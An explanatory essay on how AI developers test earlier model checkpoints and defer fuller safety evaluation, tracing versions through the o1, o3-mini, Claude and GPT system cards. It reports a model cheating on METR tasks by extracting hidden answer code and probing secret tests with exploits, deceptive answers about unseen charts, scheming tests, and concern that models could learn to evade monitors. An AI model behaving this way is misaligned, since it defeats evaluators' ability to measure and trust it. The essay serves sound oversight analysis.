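# Testing earlier versions of AI models and promising fuller evaluation after release

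## How a model is tested, reported on and released

Companies that build large language models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run safety tests on a new model before releasing it to the public. They want to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users, oversteps its permissions or goes along with harmful requests. They usually publish the results in a system card, which some developers call a model card and which can be nearly two hundred pages long.

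The tests described in a system card were often run on a different version of the model from the one now on offer, or were unfinished at launch, or both. The way a model is trained helps explain why.

### From training to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) outlines how the company made it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learned to predict text from an enormous collection of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text that other models had written. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, but it takes post-training to make the model a dependable assistant. In this stage, Anthropic fine-tuned the model towards the values in its "constitution", a document about how Claude should behave. OpenAI's post-training includes reinforcement learning, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).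 The model tries out lines of reasoning, and training strengthens the ones that earn good grades.

Training gradually changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate (the version it means to ship) and the trend across earlier snapshots. Results for Opus 5 come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, except where noted in the card.

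All this happens fast. The newest training data in Opus 5 dates from May 2026, at most twelve weeks before the launch. Outside testers can also receive new weights very late. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of what developers and evaluators have disclosed about outside testing, takes those dates from Anthropic's system card.

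Sometimes the gap is much longer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and made them on a snapshot that it elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to 9 November, 47 days later.

Release here means the first day people outside the company can use the model, even if the developer labels it "preview" or "experimental". Developers often release models in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, so its release date is the day those organisations got access.

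### What users meet besides the weights

Users never interact with a model's weights alone. The developer normally adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, which can change results considerably. Safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API (the interface for software developers) with no system prompt.

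A system prompt is also the easiest thing to change at the last minute. Anthropic found in tests that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with this largely by rewriting the claude.ai system prompt and left the fix in training to future releases. Businesses that build on the model through the API do not automatically get that prompt. Another reason for caution about such fixes is that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

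Developers also use filters to check requests or answers for dangerous content. With Claude Fable 5, questions on some sensitive topics went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so outside testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had scored.

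Developers can also use filters to make two products from one set of weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the public one, blocks some biology and cybersecurity work that Mythos permits for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair notes in each section which configuration the testers used.

Finally, the developer may route requests among several models. GPT-5 launched with a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller "mini" models took over. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, so the mix of models a person gets can change without a new launch.

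The tested version is the checkpoint on which testers ran a given test, with its settings and safeguards. The shipped version is the model as users meet it, with its system prompt, filters and settings. The two can differ even when the weights are the same. For example, OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which uses more computation on each answer, because it judged the results for the ordinary setting to be "strong proxies". That may well be right, but it is an argument rather than bridging evidence, which means results showing that findings on one version also hold for a changed one.

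### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities with these tasks, a problem that is now common because models are becoming too capable for the tests.

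A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do. For GPT-5, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about scientific charts and counted how often the model answered deceptively, as though it could see them. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. Post-training and system prompts act directly on such tendencies, so a late change is more likely to alter behaviour results than capability results, though it can alter both.

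Capability scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat. OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' consensus score, as its warning line for this test. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused a large share of the questions, and its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct. OpenAI warns that its evaluations generally give a lower bound on a model's ability, since better prompting or longer runs could bring out more.

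Another way to get around refusals is to test a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. Anthropic used one to test whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed. The fully trained model refused the tasks, which on its own would have revealed little about its ability. But a helpful-only version has different weights from the model it stands in for and can be less capable. In a test of predicting how mutations alter a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

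Developers judge test scores against a safety framework, their published rules on which tests to run, which results count as dangerous and how to respond. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Each sets thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such a weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it runs real-time filters on the model, among other protections. It admits that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1.

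The system card contains all this. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release, 3 September 2026, so its report lag, the number of days between release and the card, was zero. Within four weeks, OpenAI had revised the card to clarify the limits of its alignment tests, correct scores on a medical benchmark that it had misconfigured, and add appendices on other products. Anyone who quotes a system card should therefore note the date of the copy.

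### Why testing runs up against the release date

Tests that involve people are slower than automated benchmarks, which need little more than computing time. In human red teaming, people try to provoke a model into harmful or forbidden behaviour, and this work can continue after the model is released. Red teamers had access to successive snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI released the model on 13 May.

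Expert trials take even longer to set up. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave specialists 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the finding that 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Recruiting the specialists beforehand and grading their reports afterwards take longer than the 16 hours of work. Anthropic's policy allows it to skip its most laborious studies for models that do not push the frontier, on the grounds that those studies are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

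Outside evaluators also need time but usually get little. The first five rows below come from miclchen, who compiled the list with the help of an AI model and advises readers to check the originals. The last row is from METR (2026).

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
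| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) | 8 days, on two checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. All of these periods are shorter, but they may not be typical, because the list leaves out every model whose developer and testers kept the duration private. The lack of time has limited some evaluations. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of whether GPT-6 Astra can evade monitoring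 when working as an agent, and it noted that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

Because a model keeps changing during development, a developer that starts the slow tests early ends up testing a checkpoint it won't release. If it waits for the final weights, it has to hold back a finished model for weeks while competitors release theirs.

A third option is to release a model with wide safety margins and settle the details afterwards. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It makes a related argument that once the safeguards for a dangerous level of ability are in place, working out exactly whether the model has reached that level matters less. This seems fair, but it means relying heavily on the safeguards, which then need thorough testing of their own.

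### Three forms of deferral

A deferral is the release of a model while some part of its safety assessment or report is still to come. It takes three main forms:

- The developer tests an earlier version, and the shipped version goes out without a full set of tests of its own.
- The developer reports after release, so that for the length of the report lag people use the model without being able to read its safety results.
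- The developer leaves the full assessment to a later model, document or study, as OpenAI partly did when it wrote that laboratory trials "may ultimately change" its biological risk rating for GPT-6 Astra.

An AI developer's promise to evaluate a model more fully after release resembles a postmarketing commitment in drug regulation. This is a study that a drug maker agrees with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to carry out after approval, although the law does not require it. Studies that the law does require are called postmarketing requirements. AI developers often make their promises to no one in particular, whereas drug makers make theirs to a regulator.

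## Finding out which version was tested

A system card has one model's name on its cover, but the results inside often come from several versions of that model. Sorting them out takes five steps:

1. List every test in the card, including those that outside organisations ran.
2. Next to each test, write the version that the developer names for it.
3. Note who ran the test.
4. Compare the tested version with the one that users get.
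5. Record whatever remains unknown.

Many cards have a general statement about versions near the front, but it is sometimes wrong about a particular test. Developers often put the exceptions in footnotes, table headings and descriptions of individual tests. Searching the card for these terms turns up most of the exceptions: "checkpoint", "snapshot", "near-final", "earlier", "variant", "a version of", "pre-mitigation" and "unless otherwise noted".

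### The o1 card, test by test

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024, about three months after a trial version called o1-preview. The model is long out of date, but its system card is good to practise on because there are two editions, and OpenAI explained the model versions only in the second.

OpenAI (2024) published the first copy on the day of the release. Readers had to work out which version was tested from remarks many pages apart. Near the start, OpenAI wrote that the evaluations concerned "the full family of o1 models" and that figures for the model in production might differ slightly. Much later, it said that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1". In the introduction to the threshold tests, OpenAI described the o1 it had tested as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that had already been through safety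 training. It gave no such description for the refusal tests.

On 19 December OpenAI added a section headed "Scope of testing". In the current copy, OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. It used o1-dec5-release for its safety evaluations (refusals, jailbreaks, invented facts and bias), tests of the model's written reasoning and multilingual tests, and o1-near-final-checkpoint for the external red teaming and the threshold tests. The date at the top of the page is still 5 December, and only a footnote gives the date of the addition, so copies with the same date can differ.

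In another footnote, OpenAI said that the card did not cover the improved o1 it had launched on 17 December. That launch came two days before OpenAI explained which versions it had tested.

Going through the card test by test gives this list:

| Test | Who ran it | Version OpenAI names | Same as the 5 December release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, invented facts, bias, languages | OpenAI | o1-dec5-release | Yes |
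| Whether the model ranks system, developer and user instructions correctly | OpenAI | None | Probably |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning for deception | OpenAI | o1-dec5-release in the added section, o1-preview in the description of the test | Unclear |
| Side-by-side comparison with GPT-4o | Red teamers recruited by OpenAI | o1-near-final-checkpoint | No |
| Public jailbreaking contest | Gray Swan, a security company, with OpenAI | o1-near-final-checkpoint | No |
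| Scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share) | Apollo Research | o1-near-final-checkpoint in the added section, "o1-redteam" in the appendix | No |
| Long tasks with software tools | METR | o1-near-final-checkpoint in the added section, "an earlier checkpoint" in the description | No |
| Hacking, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | OpenAI | o1-near-final-checkpoint | No |
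| Government tests before release | US and UK AI safety institutes | "a version of the o1 model" | Unknown |

For anyone using the improved o1, every "Yes" in the last column becomes a "No".

The third column of names shows that every outside result in the card came from a checkpoint other than the one OpenAI released. The only tests on the release version were OpenAI's own.

For several rows, the "Scope of testing" section was not enough to identify the version tested. For the deception test, OpenAI had GPT-4o read a model's reasoning and look for signs that the model was knowingly misleading the user. The monitor flagged 0.17% of 102,443 responses. OpenAI presents this as a finding about o1 but writes in its description of the test that the responses came from o1-preview. The added section lists o1-dec5-release as the version used for the tests of written reasoning. Unless OpenAI reran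 the test without updating the description, one of the two statements is wrong. The description is probably right because it is more specific.

The added section also makes the red teaming look simpler than it was. OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the card that red teamers had "various snapshots" between October and early December 2024, so they must have used more than one checkpoint. The model in Apollo's sample transcripts is called "o1-redteam", which isn't on the list of checkpoints. It may be another name for the near-final one.

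OpenAI ran the threshold tests on both a research model without the safety training ("pre-mitigation") and the near-final checkpoint with it. In one chart of success rates on agentic tasks, the bar for o1 shows whichever of the two did better. OpenAI explains this in a footnote. Without the footnote, a reader would assume the bar showed a single model's score.

### Why o1 looked worse than its predecessor

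This came up in public because some of o1's scores were oddly low. In capture-the-flag hacking contests, the player must find a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 46% of high-school-level challenges, 13% of university-level ones and 13% of professional-level ones. The older o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%.

Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, said o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. Roon said the threshold tests used an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well" and were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to show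 what it can do. Asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, Roon blamed the pace of progress, which meant the company had to write more of these cards. Roon was also unsure why OpenAI had not explained this better.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the exchange and made the good objection that a test meant to catch dangerous abilities before release ought to use the model being released. The post also shows how hard it was to tell from the card as first published which version each test had used. Mowshowitz had read the card closely enough to write a long commentary, but assumed that the refusal and jailbreak tests had missed the release version and that METR had probably tested it. According to the section that OpenAI added later, the refusal and jailbreak tests used the release version and METR tested an older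 checkpoint.

The mix-up affected the conclusions. On StrongReject, a test of how well a model resists the most effective jailbreak techniques, o1 scored 0.72, below the smaller o1-mini's 0.83. Mowshowitz hoped that the real o1 had closed this gap. If the added section is right, 0.72 was the real o1's score.

Mowshowitz wrote to OpenAI on 11 December to ask which results were for the released model, and had no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December. The added section appeared six days later. But for METR's tests, the answer was already in the first copy, in the words "an earlier checkpoint". Someone noting the version next to each test would have found it.

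OpenAI wrote that the changes after the near-final checkpoint were "incremental post-training improvements", which made the model better at following formats and instructions. The base model, the product of pretraining, had stayed the same, so OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

OpenAI attributed o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. It then improved o1's instruction following between the test and the release, so the release version would probably have done better on the hacking contests, though the card doesn't show by how much.

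### Exceptions stated from the start

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after o1. This time OpenAI (2025) included the scope section in the card from the first day. OpenAI again tested two checkpoints, but it used the older one, o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint, only for red teaming and two tests of persuasion with human participants. It ran everything else on the launched model, including nearly all the threshold tests, which it had run on the older checkpoint for o1.

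The exceptions make sense, since tests with people take longest. Gray Swan's jailbreaking contest, for instance, opened to the public on 4 January, 27 days before the release. OpenAI gave much the same reasons as before for keeping the older results (small post-training improvements, same base model), but it now relied on them for only a few tests instead of its whole assessment of dangerous abilities.

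It named the near-final checkpoint again in its descriptions of the red-teaming comparison and the jailbreaking contest, so a reader who turns straight to those results finds out which model produced them. But a table about protecting secret phrases and passwords has a column headed with a third name, "o3-mini-jan31-release", which presumably means the launched checkpoint.

The o3-mini card's scores for older models can also mislead. In one test, the system message tells a model acting as a maths tutor not to give away the answer, and a student tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on this test in the o1 card and 0.62 in the o3-mini card. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o further in the meantime, and it warned readers that comparison figures for live models came from their latest versions. The GPT-5 card repeats the warning. To check a claim that a new model is safer than an old one,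 readers need to know which version of each was tested, because the old model may have changed since its own card came out.

### One snapshot, with some maximum scores

Anthropic went further than OpenAI did with o3-mini by stating in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, that it had run the evaluations on the final, released snapshot. But Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that for some tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic reported the highest score among several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards.

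Suppose three snapshots of a model score 40%, 55% and 50% on a hacking test, and the developer ships the last one. A card that gives the maximum shows 55%. If the threshold is 60%, this is a cautious way to report, because if the best snapshot is below the threshold, the shipped version is too. But 55% is a poor basis for comparing the shipped model with a rival, and an outsider who tests the shipped model and gets 50% might wrongly conclude that the developer changed it after release.

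On a test where a high score is good, such as refusing harmful requests, reporting the highest score from several snapshots would make the model look better than it is. The entry for any result reported this way should therefore be "maximum over several snapshots", not the name of the final snapshot, with a note on whether a high score is good or bad.

### From the tested version to the one on sale

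A checkpoint's name in a system card is of little use unless it can be matched to a version users can access. Developers choose a model in the API using one of two kinds of identifier. A snapshot identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version, while an alias, such as gpt-5, refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. Google tells its cloud customers that an auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic warns that its aliases "update over time". DeepSeek kept the identifier deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

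Abraham and Bucknall measured how well providers connect their published tests to the models they serve. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. These companies were scored on 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, on topics such as version identifiers, tracing safety results to versions, and retiring old models. Seven hosting services were scored on a shorter list of questions.

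One rater answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source, access date and exact passage for each score. A co-author audited the evidence to check that it justified the scores and that similar evidence received similar scores. They had set the scoring rules in advance. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

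OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average was 16.4. The answers to individual questions are more useful here than the totals:

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated identifiers in its API | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| Permits outsiders to benchmark its models under its terms of service | 3 |
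| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the tested version by a fixed API identifier | 1 |
| Gives outsiders a way to verify that the API serves the tested version | 0 |

Only Anthropic names the tested version, and Abraham and Bucknall count the requirement as only partly met because of the maximum scores in the Opus 4.7 card. The audit is reassuring, but it was not a second, independent scoring, so it is unclear how often two raters would have agreed, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. The score of zero in the last row also reflects a demanding standard. A company that tests exactly what it sells and says so still fails unless an outsider can confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters are the same.

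The standard can be met, at least for the model itself. Replicate, a hosting service, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. A tester who records the hash can check later that the service is still running an identical copy. No other company or host in the sample offers this.

*Silent Updates* uses GPT-5 as its main worked example. By most measures, GPT-5 is among the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI's card for it is forty pages long and gives results by category of harm for several variants. The results are for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of product lines. The API offers the dated snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not specify in the card which snapshot produced the results.

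OpenAI published the card on 7 August 2025, the date in the identifier, so it is a fair guess that the snapshot and the tested model are the same. But the date in an identifier does not show which checkpoint the developer tested. The name o1-dec5-release also had the right date, but OpenAI had run o1's threshold tests on a different version. The match was harder still to make for gpt-5-main, which answered most questions in ChatGPT, because the direct API access that OpenAI described in the card was to the thinking models.

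People who use a chatbot instead of the API have even less information. Seven of the nine companies offer both, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses, so for these users the answer at the fourth step is usually "unknown".

Where a customer buys access matters too:

- Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.
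- Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run and can change its output. Groq serves one of the same OpenAI models without publishing its precision.
- Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

One obvious way to settle doubts would be to rerun the published tests on the model as sold and compare the scores. Terms of service can restrict this. Cohere forbids benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building or supporting competing products, which could be read to cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall mention that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and that benchmarking was among the concerns reported at the time. An independent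 auditor is in a different position from a direct competitor, but would still benefit from reading the terms first.

### Cards and test reports from 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The card covers two models, Astra and the smaller Sol, so a list of its tests needs to show which model each result belongs to. Its contents page begins with a change log, which makes later edits much easier to spot than the footnote in the o1 card did.

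SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives an unusually exact account of what the outside tester received for its biology tests. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated "launch-candidate" configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. All the variants it tested shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. One had the biological filters switched off, an unreleased one also lacked the safeguards trained into the model, and others had the full set that users would get.

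The checkpoint alone is not enough to identify a tested version. With the filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had often refused in the same set-up. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused them throughout. A record of only "GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release checkpoint" would not show which of these results applied. A better entry would be "launch candidate received on 6 November, 11 days before release", followed by the state of the filters.

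The newest Fable and Mythos are again one model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos has fewer filters, so a result for one may not hold for the other. According to the card for the 5.1 pair, Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but the public gets Fable 5.1. Testing Mythos is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, but a member of the public who wants to know how often Fable blocks harmless biology questions needs results from Fable.

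The card itself can also contain the wrong name. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and two days later it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level, a setting for how hard the model works on a task, at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark. Both details help identify the tested version. Anyone who had made a list from the original card would have had several wrong entries, and could have learned this only from the change log.

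Mythos 5.2, by contrast, is a case of one snapshot with two names. METR's summary in the system card calls it "Claude Mythos 5.2", and the label METR uses elsewhere, "Model 3 Early", is the only sign of how unfinished the snapshot may have been. METR explains the connection in its own post about the evaluation, where it also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. That disclosure belongs in the record under who ran the test.

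For Google, *Silent Updates* discusses Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro card gives the model family's name but no snapshot identifier that a customer could request. In the 3.1 Pro card, Google reports changes in refusal rates and other safety results relative to 3 Pro, and Abraham and Bucknall credit it for the comparison. But without a fixed identifier for the tested version, an outsider repeating the comparison could not be sure of using the same two models.

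## Deciding whether results from an earlier version still apply

Suppose a developer ran its hacking tests on a checkpoint three weeks older than the model it released. The results may still apply, but someone has to justify applying them. For a capability test, this mostly means checking whether the score was low enough that the model could have improved since and still be under the threshold. This doesn't work for behaviour tests, because later training can make a model's conduct better or worse.

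### The sum behind "below the threshold"

A capability result from an earlier checkpoint supports the claim that the shipped version is below a threshold only if:

tested score + elicitation allowance + training allowance < threshold

The elicitation allowance is the most that better prompts, better tools or more attempts could have added to the score. The training allowance is the most that training after the checkpoint could have added.

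In an example with invented numbers, a developer's threshold on a hacking test is 60%, and a checkpoint succeeds in 36% of 400 attempts. Given chance variation over that many attempts, the true success rate could be about 41%, so 41 is the safer number to use. The testers raised the score by five points in their last few days of improving the tools, and they doubt that anyone could gain more than ten points beyond that. The score had also been rising by about two points per snapshot, and three more snapshots are due before release, which adds six points. The total is 41 + 10 + 6 = 57, so the test narrowly supports "below the threshold".

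If the elicitation allowance were 15 points, the total would be 62, which would leave it unclear whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then retest the final model, do more elicitation work to replace the guessed allowance with a measured one, or apply the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose the last option for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections against weapons misuse.

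The two allowances can also overlap. If a checkpoint often fails because it misreads instructions, either better prompts or more post-training might fix the problem. They can compound too, since a more capable model may make better use of good tools. Adding the allowances together therefore gives only a rough estimate, and a total just under the threshold is weak evidence that the released model will stay below it.

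OpenAI argued that results from o1's near-final checkpoint still applied because the later changes were "incremental". This was a claim that the training allowance was small, but OpenAI did not give a number for it.

### Tests that err on the safe side

Developers have two main ways to make an early test conservative, meaning more likely to overstate the shipped model's ability than to understate it.

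The first is to test a helpful-only version. Refusals don't lower its score, so the elicitation allowance can be smaller. The users who would try hardest to misuse a model would also try to get past its refusals, so this version is closer to the model they might end up using. But the training that removes refusals can leave some in place, as Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It can also make the model slightly less capable, as OpenAI's protein test of GPT-6 Astra suggests.

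The second way is to report the highest score from several checkpoints. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic tested several ordinary and several helpful-only snapshots as well as the release candidates. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so ability in a given area didn't rise steadily throughout training. Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in the report it based its decision on.

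Using the highest score from several snapshots also adds a small safety margin. If three snapshots each have a true success rate of 40% and get 100 attempts each, their scores will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 44%. The margin is only reliable if the release candidate is one of the snapshots. Otherwise, the developer still needs an allowance for the training that came after the last snapshot it tested.

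A developer can also rely on its assessment of a different model that is at least as capable. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Similarly, the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR (2026) reviewed, covers Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". This is a sensible way to avoid repeating slow studies, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in the area a threshold concerns, as the Claude 4 snapshots show, so the developer has to compare the models in each area.

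### How much elicitation can add

METR's tests of OpenAI's first reasoning models show how hard the elicitation allowance is to estimate. In September 2024, METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. METR had about ten days of access, which was too short to eliminate spurious failures, where a model fails because of something like a misunderstood tool format and not because the task is too hard. Even in that time, scores rose substantially after a little work on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop.

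METR had the same problem when it tested o1 itself, using an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. It judged about 70% of the failures spurious. One of its researchers cautioned that METR defines "spurious" broadly, and estimated that modest work had fixed about half of such problems in previous models.

These figures imply a large allowance. Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks. At these rates, 42 of the 60 points it misses are spurious failures, and modest work would fix half of those. If the model then succeeded on all of those tasks, its score would rise by 21 points to 61%. A tester who reported 40% without an allowance would greatly underestimate what the model could do a few months after release, when thousands of developers had built better tools for it. The coding ability of o1-preview, for example, improved a good deal after release thanks to new scaffolds.

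In April 2025, METR again had relatively little time to test a new model, OpenAI's o3, and used only simple scaffolds. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores.

Although one successful prompt is enough to prove that a model can do something, testers can't rule out an ability just because all their prompts failed. To establish a real upper limit on a model's abilities before release, they need some advantage over future users, such as a version without refusals or permission to fine-tune the model on the task, but they rarely get much of an advantage.

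Testing also takes longer than it looks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks the model is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try out scaffolds on a small set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, around 1,000 runs in all. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the day it takes in theory, because infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to be faulty, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for cheating. An evaluator with ten days may not finish one round, and if the developer sends a new checkpoint halfway through, the evaluator has to either start again or report on the old one.

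### The right version, and still no clear answer

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. It gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and access to the model's raw reasoning. The results therefore needed no allowance for further training, and refusals should not have lowered the scores much.

But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted those runs:

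| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its tasks are too easy to give reliable estimates above 16 hours, and the interval around even the lowest estimate extends well past that. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, based mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI went further and put Sol below "High", the level beneath Critical.

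I would trust METR's conclusion more than its numbers. The best current models were probably so far from full automation that even a poor measurement was good enough to support the conclusion. As that gap closes, evidence of the same quality will support only much weaker conclusions.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says it didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers provide access and computing credits. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 of its 15 model evaluations were partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen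 models, whose weights anyone can download, so an evaluator can test the released weights themselves.

In January 2025, METR argued that testing a model before release is probably necessary but, even when it goes well, "insufficient to ensure safety on its own". Before release, thieves can steal the model's weights, employees can misuse it, and a model with bad goals can do harm while the company uses it internally. METR therefore recommended testing earlier in development, forecasting what future models will be able to do, strengthening security, and being more open about unreleased models.

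In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR took some comfort in how easy the model's misbehaviour was to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would catch worse problems. If later models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught them to avoid detection. Outsiders can't determine whether this has happened from ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need access to the company's internal systems.

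Companies have good reasons besides convenience to test early checkpoints. If a model could cause harm inside the company, testing only the release version comes too late. An early test is useful if the company acts on the results and then tests again.

### How much later training can add

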